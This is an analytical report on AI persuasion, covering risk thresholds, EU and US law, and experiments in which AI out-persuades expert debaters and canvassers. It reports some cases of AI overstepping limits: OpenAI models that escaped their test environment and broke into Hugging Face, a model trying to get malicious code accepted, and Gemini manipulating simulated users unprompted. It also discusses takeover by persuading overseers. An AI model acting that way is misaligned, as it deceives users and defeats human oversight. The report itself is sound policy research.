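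Liu and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models are significantly more persuasive than the previous generation. That is probably true of the models' effect on this AI voter, though the evidence comes mainly from one of the two tests. The most persuasive models also differ between the tests. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing opinions but the highest at winning votes.

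GPT-5.2 came last in the voting test, at 65.3 per cent, and had the smallest average shift in the other test. Its low scores may reflect reluctance to persuade, as in the conspiracy experiment. If so, a user who got around its safeguards would have a much stronger persuader than the results suggest.

A warning line that every new model crosses cannot help anyone decide which release to delay. It can still justify a routine check, and Shanghai AI Lab recommends little more than that: safety reviews, further training and restrictions on particular uses. OpenAI's old Medium level worked similarly, since models could reach it and still be released. The published scores are a more useful record of how quickly models are improving than the zones, which changed little between the two reports.

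Even as a record, the opinion-reversal test can show little further improvement, because one model already scores 98.8 per cent. Raising the warning line would not help for long. Scores on the test with people ranged from 41 to 63 per cent, which left far more room for improvement. Repeating that test with the newer models would have shown whether they had become better at persuading people as well as AIs.

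### Training the target to resist

Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy that changes the listener rather than the persuader. They collected 9,566 records of human behaviour and used GPT-4o to add reasoning and personality descriptions showing how different people resist persuasion. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on this material, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for holding their position on topics they strongly supported or opposed.

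Eight other models then tried to persuade the trained ones. The larger Qwen model's average shift fell by 49 per cent, from 3.29 points to 1.68. For the smaller model, Liu and colleagues report a fall of 62 per cent, from 3.56 points to 1.34, but their individual results average 3.33 before training, which would make the reduction about 60 per cent. The trained models showed no loss of general ability in tests of coding and scientific knowledge.

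This could protect an AI agent that negotiates or shops for someone. It does nothing for a person talking to a persuasive model.

Resistance to persuasion can also be helpful or harmful. The training rewarded the models for keeping strong opinions whether or not those opinions were right, so it could make them as resistant to a user with a valid correction as to a fraudster. The coding and science tests would not reveal this, so the researchers would have to give the trained models good arguments against false beliefs and see whether they still changed their minds.

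### What yellow means for an open-weight model

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their framework in July 2026. It keeps the yellow and red lines, with red lines for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion guide that adapts the framework for open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

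Tse and colleagues recommend against immediate full release of a yellow-zone model, because the usual yellow-zone safeguards are deployment controls, which stop working once a model's parameters are released. The developer could give access to vetted researchers first, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer the model through its own service while it decides on full release. They also advise setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models and testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it.

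Under the 60 per cent line, developers who followed this advice would have to restrict nearly every capable open-weight model because of a skill that the test cannot identify as harmful. Four of the ten models tested in February were open-weight, and all four crossed the line, including Z.AI's own GLM-4.7, which reversed the AI voter's opinion 97 per cent of the time.

The guide suggests two ways to avoid that result. One is to assess marginal risk, which would be low if most available models are similarly persuasive. The other is to consider how well society can withstand the harm, for instance how many people have learned to recognise misinformation. Tse and colleagues accept that the same capability could then be tolerable in one society but not in another. That is realistic about persuasion, but it creates a problem for open-weight developers, who cannot choose where their models are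 downloaded.

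## How European and American law treats manipulation by AI

The European Union's rules on manipulation are binding, unlike Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning lines, which developers are free to ignore. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of them. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but they barely cover persuasion.

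### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 makes a manipulative AI system illegal only if four conditions hold at once. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set them out:

- Someone puts the system on the market, brings it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
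- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm.

None of these conditions sets a level of persuasive skill, as the Commission's examples of two health chatbots show. One is meant to support a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users are likely to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, even if the provider intended no harm. The other uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Although it could easily be the more persuasive of the two, it falls outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

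Whether a provider breaks Article 5 depends on the chatbot's method as well as the result. If the fitness chatbot had openly argued for hard training, described the risks accurately and left the choice to the user, that would have been lawful persuasion. The Commission describes such persuasion as transparent, accurate and respectful of people's freedom to decide. If a user then trained too hard, the provider might have other legal problems, but it would not have broken Article 5.

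The ban can apply even when a system learns manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. This could matter for ordinary businesses, since Gemini 3 Pro sometimes manipulated simulated users without being instructed to. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It also points to European consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. Article 5 might therefore cover paltering, the use of true statements to mislead people.

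Tests of persuasion could still be useful evidence. Authorities can act before harm happens, but they need good reason to think a technique can impair people's decisions. An experiment like the one by Sabour and colleagues, which measured movement towards harmful options, could help show this. A general persuasion score would not, because it doesn't identify the technique or the harm.

Political manipulation is the hardest case. The main harms the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, although it accepts that wider harm to society can add to them. A voter who switches parties because of a forged document usually hasn't lost health or money. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisers to label their adverts and get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online, but a covert operation is unlikely to ask for consent.

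The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines: up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The duty to set a threshold

The AI Act's other rules on manipulation apply before anyone has misused a model. They cover developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could affect society on a large scale. The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to show companies how to meet them. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

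The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone carry out a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at much of the public or at people who make important decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises the risk from conversations with several turns and from influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

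The Code is broader than Article 5, because a distorted belief can count even if nobody acts on it. It is also broader than Google DeepMind's threshold, which considers only people who interact with the model. Under the Code, a company would have to consider targeted messages that a propagandist writes with the model and sends to millions of people. But the Code does not define "distortion", and it lists persuasion alongside deception, so a company has to decide for itself when an honest but one-sided campaign becomes manipulation.

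For each risk, signatories to the Code must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable, a company can use other criteria for most risks, but not for the four listed risks, which include manipulation. The Code therefore requires a capability threshold for manipulation, even though nobody has shown which level of persuasive skill corresponds to unacceptable harm.

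Companies have some room to deal with this problem because a tier can also include a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and estimates of risk. For example, a company could define a tier by a certain persuasive effect and a certain rate of agreeing to deceive people. That would at least distinguish GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, from equally persuasive models that complied. Under the Code, the company chooses the numbers and must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

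A company can still release a model that reaches a tier if it judges the risk acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It must have described in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Otherwise, if the risk is not acceptable, it must fix the problem before going ahead, which may mean restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring its use and limiting access to vetted users. Its preamble also encourages methods that reduce a risk while keeping beneficial capabilities.

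The Code sets a higher standard of evidence than most published persuasion tests meet. Evaluators should try to draw out the model's full ability and, where appropriate, have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that they don't mistake refusal for inability. Companies must usually also bring in independent evaluators. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.

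Under the Code, speed and irreversibility can make a risk more serious, whereas OpenAI requires both. The Code also counts harm to democracy. The European approach therefore settles, for its own purposes, a question that OpenAI left open when it removed persuasion.

### Who signed, and what the EU has enforced

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported the Code's safety work but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and TechInformed reports that it had called the Code too restrictive. None of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and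 Moonshot, are on the list.

Fewer companies have to assess manipulation than the number of signatories suggests. The safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice is still bound by the AI Act and must show in some other way that it complies, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signing was expected to bring less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Following the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it has complied with the Act, but doesn't prove that it has.

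The duties for developers of advanced models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

EU enforcement so far has consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats such incidents as the first real test of the rules. In one, which OpenAI confirmed in July, two of its models left their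 test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That was a failure of control and computer security, so the EU's handling of it will reveal little about how strictly it would judge a manipulation threshold.

Article 5 depends largely on national authorities for enforcement, and many countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their central contact would be, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

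Companies are also still working out what the Code requires. The signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, spent part of its third meeting on how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This is an early step, because a company needs to know which harms it is trying to prevent before it can choose a test or a numerical threshold.

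### What other companies' frameworks cover

Despite the Code, few companies set a threshold for persuasion in the frameworks they publish voluntarily. The entries for Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Yes, through Google |
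| Anthropic | No threshold in its voluntary policy; a separate framework for regulators covers harmful manipulation | Yes |
| OpenAI | Left out of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Left out; covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy | Yes |
| xAI | Not listed; covers malicious use, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Yes |
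| Meta | Left out, but covers large-scale scams | No |
| NVIDIA | Named as a potential risk, without a capability threshold | No |

OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI have therefore promised European regulators a manipulation tier that is missing from the frameworks in the table. The two can be consistent, because a company can write one framework for its own decisions and another for a regulator, as Anthropic has done. OpenAI's European filings have to cover manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework does not. The AI Office receives each company's full framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk, so the public might not be able to tell a strict tier from a very lax one.

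Meta's reasons for leaving out persuasion resemble OpenAI's. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, uses four criteria that closely match OpenAI's, including that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually or can be partly remedied, and it leaves those to its other safety processes. Persuasion is also missing from Meta's list of emerging risks that need more research, which includes nuclear weapons and AI control of drones or power grids.

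Meta does cover one harmful use of persuasion under cybersecurity, where it lists large financial losses from scams in which AI finds victims, writes the messages and builds trust over time. A fraud threshold avoids much of the problem with a general persuasion threshold, because mass scams have almost no legitimate purpose. It is the closest any of these companies comes to a persuasion threshold like the biological one, which also concerns a task with few harmless versions.

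Meta plans to identify what currently limits scammers most and test whether a model could remove that obstacle. Its examples are moving money without detection and running tens of thousands of fake accounts, rather than persuading victims. This seems sensible if scammers already know how to persuade people but lack the time and staff to do it on a larger scale. Testing for these abilities would also interfere less with helpful persuasion, since a doctor's chatbot, for example, doesn't need them.

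Meta has also changed its test for when safeguards apply. Under its 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under the new one, it is generally whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is easier to meet for fraud, where a model is rarely the only tool available. But the new framework also lets Meta continue developing a model at the critical level if safeguards reduce the risk enough, whereas the old one required Meta to stop.

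### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The AI model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
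- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion counts only as a means to one of these ends. Theft includes obtaining money by false pretences, so a model that ran a huge fraud by itself could qualify. But most scams consist of many small thefts, which may not count as a single incident, and a person usually directs them. A model that talked an engineer into switching off its monitoring might also qualify, if its escape could lead to enough deaths or losses. A campaign that swung an election would not qualify, and neither would one that persuaded people to refuse a vaccine, even if thousands died, because neither fits any of the three descriptions.

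The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, set the limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered a wider range of crimes by a model acting without meaningful human involvement, which made it easier to include fraud. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither wording of the definition covers lawful political persuasion, however effective or one-sided it is.

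Anthropic wrote its separate framework partly to comply with SB 53, but the framework more likely covers manipulation because of the European Code, since the Californian definition hardly requires it. Other American laws cover some manipulation. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and federal consumer law bans deceptive business practices. Like Article 5, these laws apply to what someone does with a model, not to how persuasive the model is.

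### Free speech and the choice between approaches

The American laws are relatively clear. Courts can count deaths and estimate financial losses, whereas there is no agreed way to measure how distorted an electorate's beliefs are. The narrow definition also keeps officials out of arguments about which political opinions people should hold. But under these laws, a developer could release a model far more persuasive than any human campaigner without having to assess how it might affect an election.

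Article 5 protects helpful persuasion better than a capability threshold does, because a developer can comply without making its model worse at reassuring patients. It works best when there is an identifiable victim, such as someone who lost their savings to a chatbot posing as a relative. It is much weaker against a campaign that slightly shifts the views of a million people. An experiment could show that the campaign changed the average vote, but not which voters changed their vote because of it or what significant harm each of them suffered.

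The case for the Code is that it makes companies look for such effects before release, when they can still change the model or limit access. This is worthwhile even if the first tiers are poorly chosen, because a company that has to justify its tiers must explain how persuasion would lead to harm. The danger is that companies will treat a high persuasion score as proof of manipulation and make the model less persuasive for everyone.

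The Code's broad definition also raises a free-speech problem. Political argument aims to change people's beliefs, and a government that can punish "distortion" could use that power against its critics. Even without direct orders, a company worried about fines might stop its model from arguing for controversial positions, which would affect campaigners who wanted help making their case and users who wanted to hear it.

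In the United States, a similar rule would be hard to defend under the Constitution. In 2012 the Supreme Court refused to exclude false statements in general from the First Amendment's protection of speech, although fraud can still be punished. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it probably violated the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, but people who use one to campaign certainly have free speech rights.

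These objections are weaker against Article 5, which requires a manipulative technique and significant harm as well as a change of mind, and against a duty to test models, since measuring persuasion doesn't silence anyone. They become serious when a company has to decide how to respond to a high score on such a test. Safeguards against forged evidence or false identities would be easier to justify than limits on political topics or on persuasiveness in general, because honest advocates on every side could still use the model.

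## AI against expert human persuaders, and what a human-level threshold would mean

A company that has to choose a manipulation tier for European regulators might set it at the level of an expert human persuader, which would be easier to picture than a score on a scale. OpenAI's 2023 levels also compared models with people. But AI has already passed the expert level in text conversations, according to *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Unlike most persuasion tests, these included skilled human persuaders.

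### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human persuader or an AI model without telling them which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The researchers instructed them to focus on information, the approach that worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

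| Human persuaders | Background | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Recruited from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
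| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached debaters | Members of the same group after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the debaters were world champions, and the group chose the ten topics. They had three weeks' notice and did an average of eight hours of paid research, and the best performer won £1,000. The AI still beat them on average, and no individual did better than the AI's average. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The AI's lead held on all ten topics and was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal.

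For the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They went on to write longer messages with about 50 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which was not statistically significant. Their gap to the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, partly because the AI itself did slightly worse in the second experiment. (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because that figure pools the AI's results from all three experiments.)

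The expert canvassers and debaters were in an unfamiliar setting, since they normally speak but here had to type to strangers, with copying and pasting disabled. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may listen more to someone they already know, such as a friend or their own doctor. So the experiments show that AI beats skilled strangers at short text conversations, which is a narrower finding than that it beats expert persuaders in general.

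The effects had also mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Raising money for a charity

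The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, while the latest figures put it at slightly more than three times. Both ratios are imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more reliable.

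The sums at stake in the study were tiny, whereas donors to AppcoUK's campaigns for Save the Children had given their own money, a total of £824,297 from 22,583 people, or about £36.50 each. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the study overstates its result for this reason. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

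Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a highly persuasive model can do good, although OpenAI's 2023 framework would have counted such a result towards a higher risk rating.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

The AI could write longer replies than the debaters and send them faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore also tested a constrained AI in the second experiment, which aimed for about 51 words per reply and waited an average of 92 seconds before sending each one.

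The constrained AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same AI without the limits.

Keeping replies short took some work, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers corrected for this by changing the target every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already completed, the next target was

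**(E − p·M) / (1 − p)**

Suppose they wanted an average of 51 words, and the model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. In the end the replies averaged 55 words.

The limits seem to have worked mainly by reducing how much information the AI could provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at normal speed and about 12 when constrained. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned correspondingly less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and people.

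This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers limited length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered more. They also didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The coached debaters' reported improvement implies they made only four or five claims per conversation, while the constrained AI apparently made more than twice as many and did no better.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how strongly they felt that the partner had lied.

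### A speed limit as a safeguard

A company could use limits like those on the constrained AI as a deployment control, by restricting how much its model writes in conversations about politics or making it pause before each reply.

But a speed limit would weaken helpful persuasion too. In the second experiment, the limits reduced the AI's effect by about 30 per cent. If they did the same in every conversation, the persuasive effect, e, in the net-value model would fall by 30 per cent. This would shrink both gains and losses without turning a loss into a gain.

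The experiment covered only policy debates, but it is reasonable to infer that its result extends to helpful persuasion, because conversations that correct false beliefs also depend on facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that GPT-4o could raise or lower conspiracy beliefs about equally, which suggests that a limit on its output would affect both helpful and harmful persuasion. The limit might weaken corrections more, since explaining why a claim is wrong often takes longer than making it. A mild limit could have little effect on either. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand halved the length of a debunking model's replies, they detected no difference in its effect.

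Propagandists could also compensate for the limit more easily than the people who benefit from persuasion. An automated account loses little by waiting 92 seconds, because it can hold thousands of other conversations in the meantime. To offset a 30 per cent weaker effect, an operator would need about 43 per cent more conversations. A nervous patient has only one conversation, and ten replies would mean waiting about 15 minutes. Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio could fall below 1, meaning the limit would reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

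A limit would also be easy to avoid. Someone building a service on the model could request several short replies and join them, and anyone running an open-weight model could ignore the limit. The constrained AI also scored 7.5 points higher on seeming human, which would help a covert operation whose accounts need to pass as real people.

A better case for slower replies is that they could protect people's judgement. Someone who receives 300 words of claims every few seconds can't check them all, and may be persuaded by the quantity alone. A pause would give users time to think, whichever side the model argued. But people who accept a view without thinking it through tend to abandon it sooner, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people.

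### A threshold at expert level

AI has already crossed an expert-level threshold, at least in text, so a company that adopted one today would get no early warning from it. The researchers collected their data between October 2025 and May 2026, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have released stronger models since. The company would have to add safeguards immediately or argue that outperforming debaters in text chat doesn't count as crossing the threshold.

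A human-level threshold would also have to specify which humans to use. The random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points and the coached debaters by 9.7, so the threshold could about double depending on the comparison group. Reply speed matters just as much. The same AI was clearly more persuasive than the coached debaters at full speed but only about as persuasive at human speed, so a company could change whether its product crosses the threshold by changing how fast it replies.

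The larger problem is that expert-level persuasion has no clear connection to harm. In biology, expert help is dangerous because few people know how to make a weapon, and most of them don't want to make one. Skilled persuaders are much easier to find, and parties, companies and governments have always been able to hire them, including for bad causes. A model that matches them therefore doesn't by itself make a new kind of harm possible.

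AI changes the price and supply of persuasion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign spends about $100 to win over one voter by traditional methods and $48 to $75 with AI. These figures include the cost of reaching people, which a better persuader would still incur. A saving of a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign, but it falls far short of the free persuasion that OpenAI feared in 2023.

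Hackenburg and colleagues worry more about who would gain influence. Large campaigns and governments could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they employ. Even if every side had access to the best models, their developers could still tilt a debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activist groups compete with richer rivals. A company that responded to a human-level threshold by reserving its most persuasive model for large customers might therefore concentrate influence further.

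An expert-level result is still a good reason to investigate further. A company could test whether the model also beats people at specific harmful tasks, such as fraud, and monitor its products for signs of such misuse. The result alone doesn't justify making the model less persuasive.

### Persuasion outside experiments

Some researchers doubt that these results mean much in ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this and lost heavily. He argues that if the adverts had caused a late swing, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

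This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion. An advert can't answer a voter's objections, and so many things affect an election that a modest effect of AI would be hard to see in the result.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. In one campaign that used them to text with voters, only 1.7 per cent of the people targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting a million people would produce 17,000 replies and between 1,700 and 3,400 long conversations. Even a brilliant persuader could hardly change a national result with so few conversations, so the figures measure the chatbots' reach more than their skill.

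Simon also thinks the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. Experimenters pay people to read what the AI writes, while a campaign has to compete with everything else on a voter's phone. He expects this to limit AI persuasion for good causes as well as bad ones. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree that a 14-minute text conversation would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and note that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

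*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch 2026, written for Forethought) defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, starting movements and changing what people pay attention to. By that definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional. One reason is that industries built on persuasion seem to be adopting AI at about the normal rate for office work, and much more slowly than software engineers are. If AI could do most of a salesperson's job, we would expect faster adoption. But companies may also hold back because of habit, legal risk or the fear of annoying customers.

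Other evidence suggests that AI can influence people in more realistic conditions. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues had people talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to Simon, the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do. Tadepalli puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advert. The candidates and campaigns were real, so AI persuasion isn't confined to policies that people have barely thought about. But the participants had agreed to take part, and telling a researcher whom you prefer is different from voting.

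An experiment on Reddit removed that limitation. Researchers in Zurich had AI accounts join ChangeMyView, the forum that also supplied material for OpenAI's persuasion test, without telling its users. Linch recounts that the accounts changed people's minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of real users. They argued under invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

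The experiment was unethical, but Linch argues that this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for serious harm will lie too. The participants also didn't know they were taking part in research. However, users of ChangeMyView post there because they want others to argue with them, so the AI never had to win their attention. The invented identities also make it hard to tell how much of the success came from good arguments and how much from false personal stories. In OpenAI's earlier test on material from the same forum, GPT-4o scored at roughly the 78th percentile, but that score was based on raters' opinions of the arguments, so the two percentiles are not directly comparable.

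Attention is also a weaker defence for people whose work requires them to respond to strangers. Recruiters read applications and open-source maintainers review contributions, so both will usually give a stranger at least some attention, and an attacker needs only one person to agree. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which draws on two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

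An AI that people already use has their attention too. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. People were most attached to AI that was moderately eager to form a relationship. A companion app, or a general assistant that someone consults every day, could return to a subject many times without finding a new audience. Most persuasion tests use single conversations, so they don't measure this kind of influence.

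Lack of reach may therefore explain why AI has not visibly changed elections, but it gives much less protection to a recruiter, a software maintainer or a lonely user. The average effect on policy opinions is a poor measure of the danger to them. A threshold would be more useful if it covered a specific task, such as getting a maintainer to approve harmful code, since hardly any honest user needs help with that.

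### Persuasion beyond the best humans

Linch's December essay is about persuasion beyond expert level. It defines superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. An AI could meet this definition without anything like hypnosis, for example by being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

The essay argues that AI could reach this level soon, and that many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover depend on it. An AI that can't yet act freely in the world might persuade people to act for it. Linch also describes catastrophes without a takeover, in which people come to believe false things that leave them less able to handle the arrival of superhuman AI, or permanently adopt values they would have rejected after more thought.

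This argument supports a capability threshold better than the ordinary misuse of persuasion does. In the net-value model, a limit on e makes sense if harm grows faster than benefit at high levels of skill, which is plausible here. A model doesn't have to be superhuman to encourage someone to stop smoking or take their medicine, so much of the benefit of persuasion is available at lower levels. A takeover would be permanent, and no number of successful health conversations would make up for it. A limit would still give up some benefit, since a superhuman diplomat might prevent a war.

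The right safeguard also depends on who chooses the goal. Identity checks can reduce harm from malicious users, but they do nothing if the model is pursuing a goal of its own. In that case, the risk depends little on what share of users have bad intentions, and it is more natural to limit the skill itself. The threshold would have to apply before the company used the model internally, because the employees who supervise it would be among the first people it needed to persuade.

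Such a threshold would resemble OpenAI's old Critical level more than its Medium one. It should be somewhat below the level of the best human persuaders, to leave a margin for error. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research. If automated research comes first, progress from professional-level to superhuman persuasion could be fast, which would call for a wider margin.

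Choosing the test would be difficult. A four-point lead over debaters doesn't show how close a model is to being a superhuman diplomat, and most existing experiments involve one short conversation about a low-stakes subject. A company would need evidence from several settings, such as spoken negotiation, relationships that last for weeks, and attempts to get a trained employee to break a rule. Skilled human negotiators and con artists could attempt the same tasks for comparison, as the debaters and canvassers did for text.

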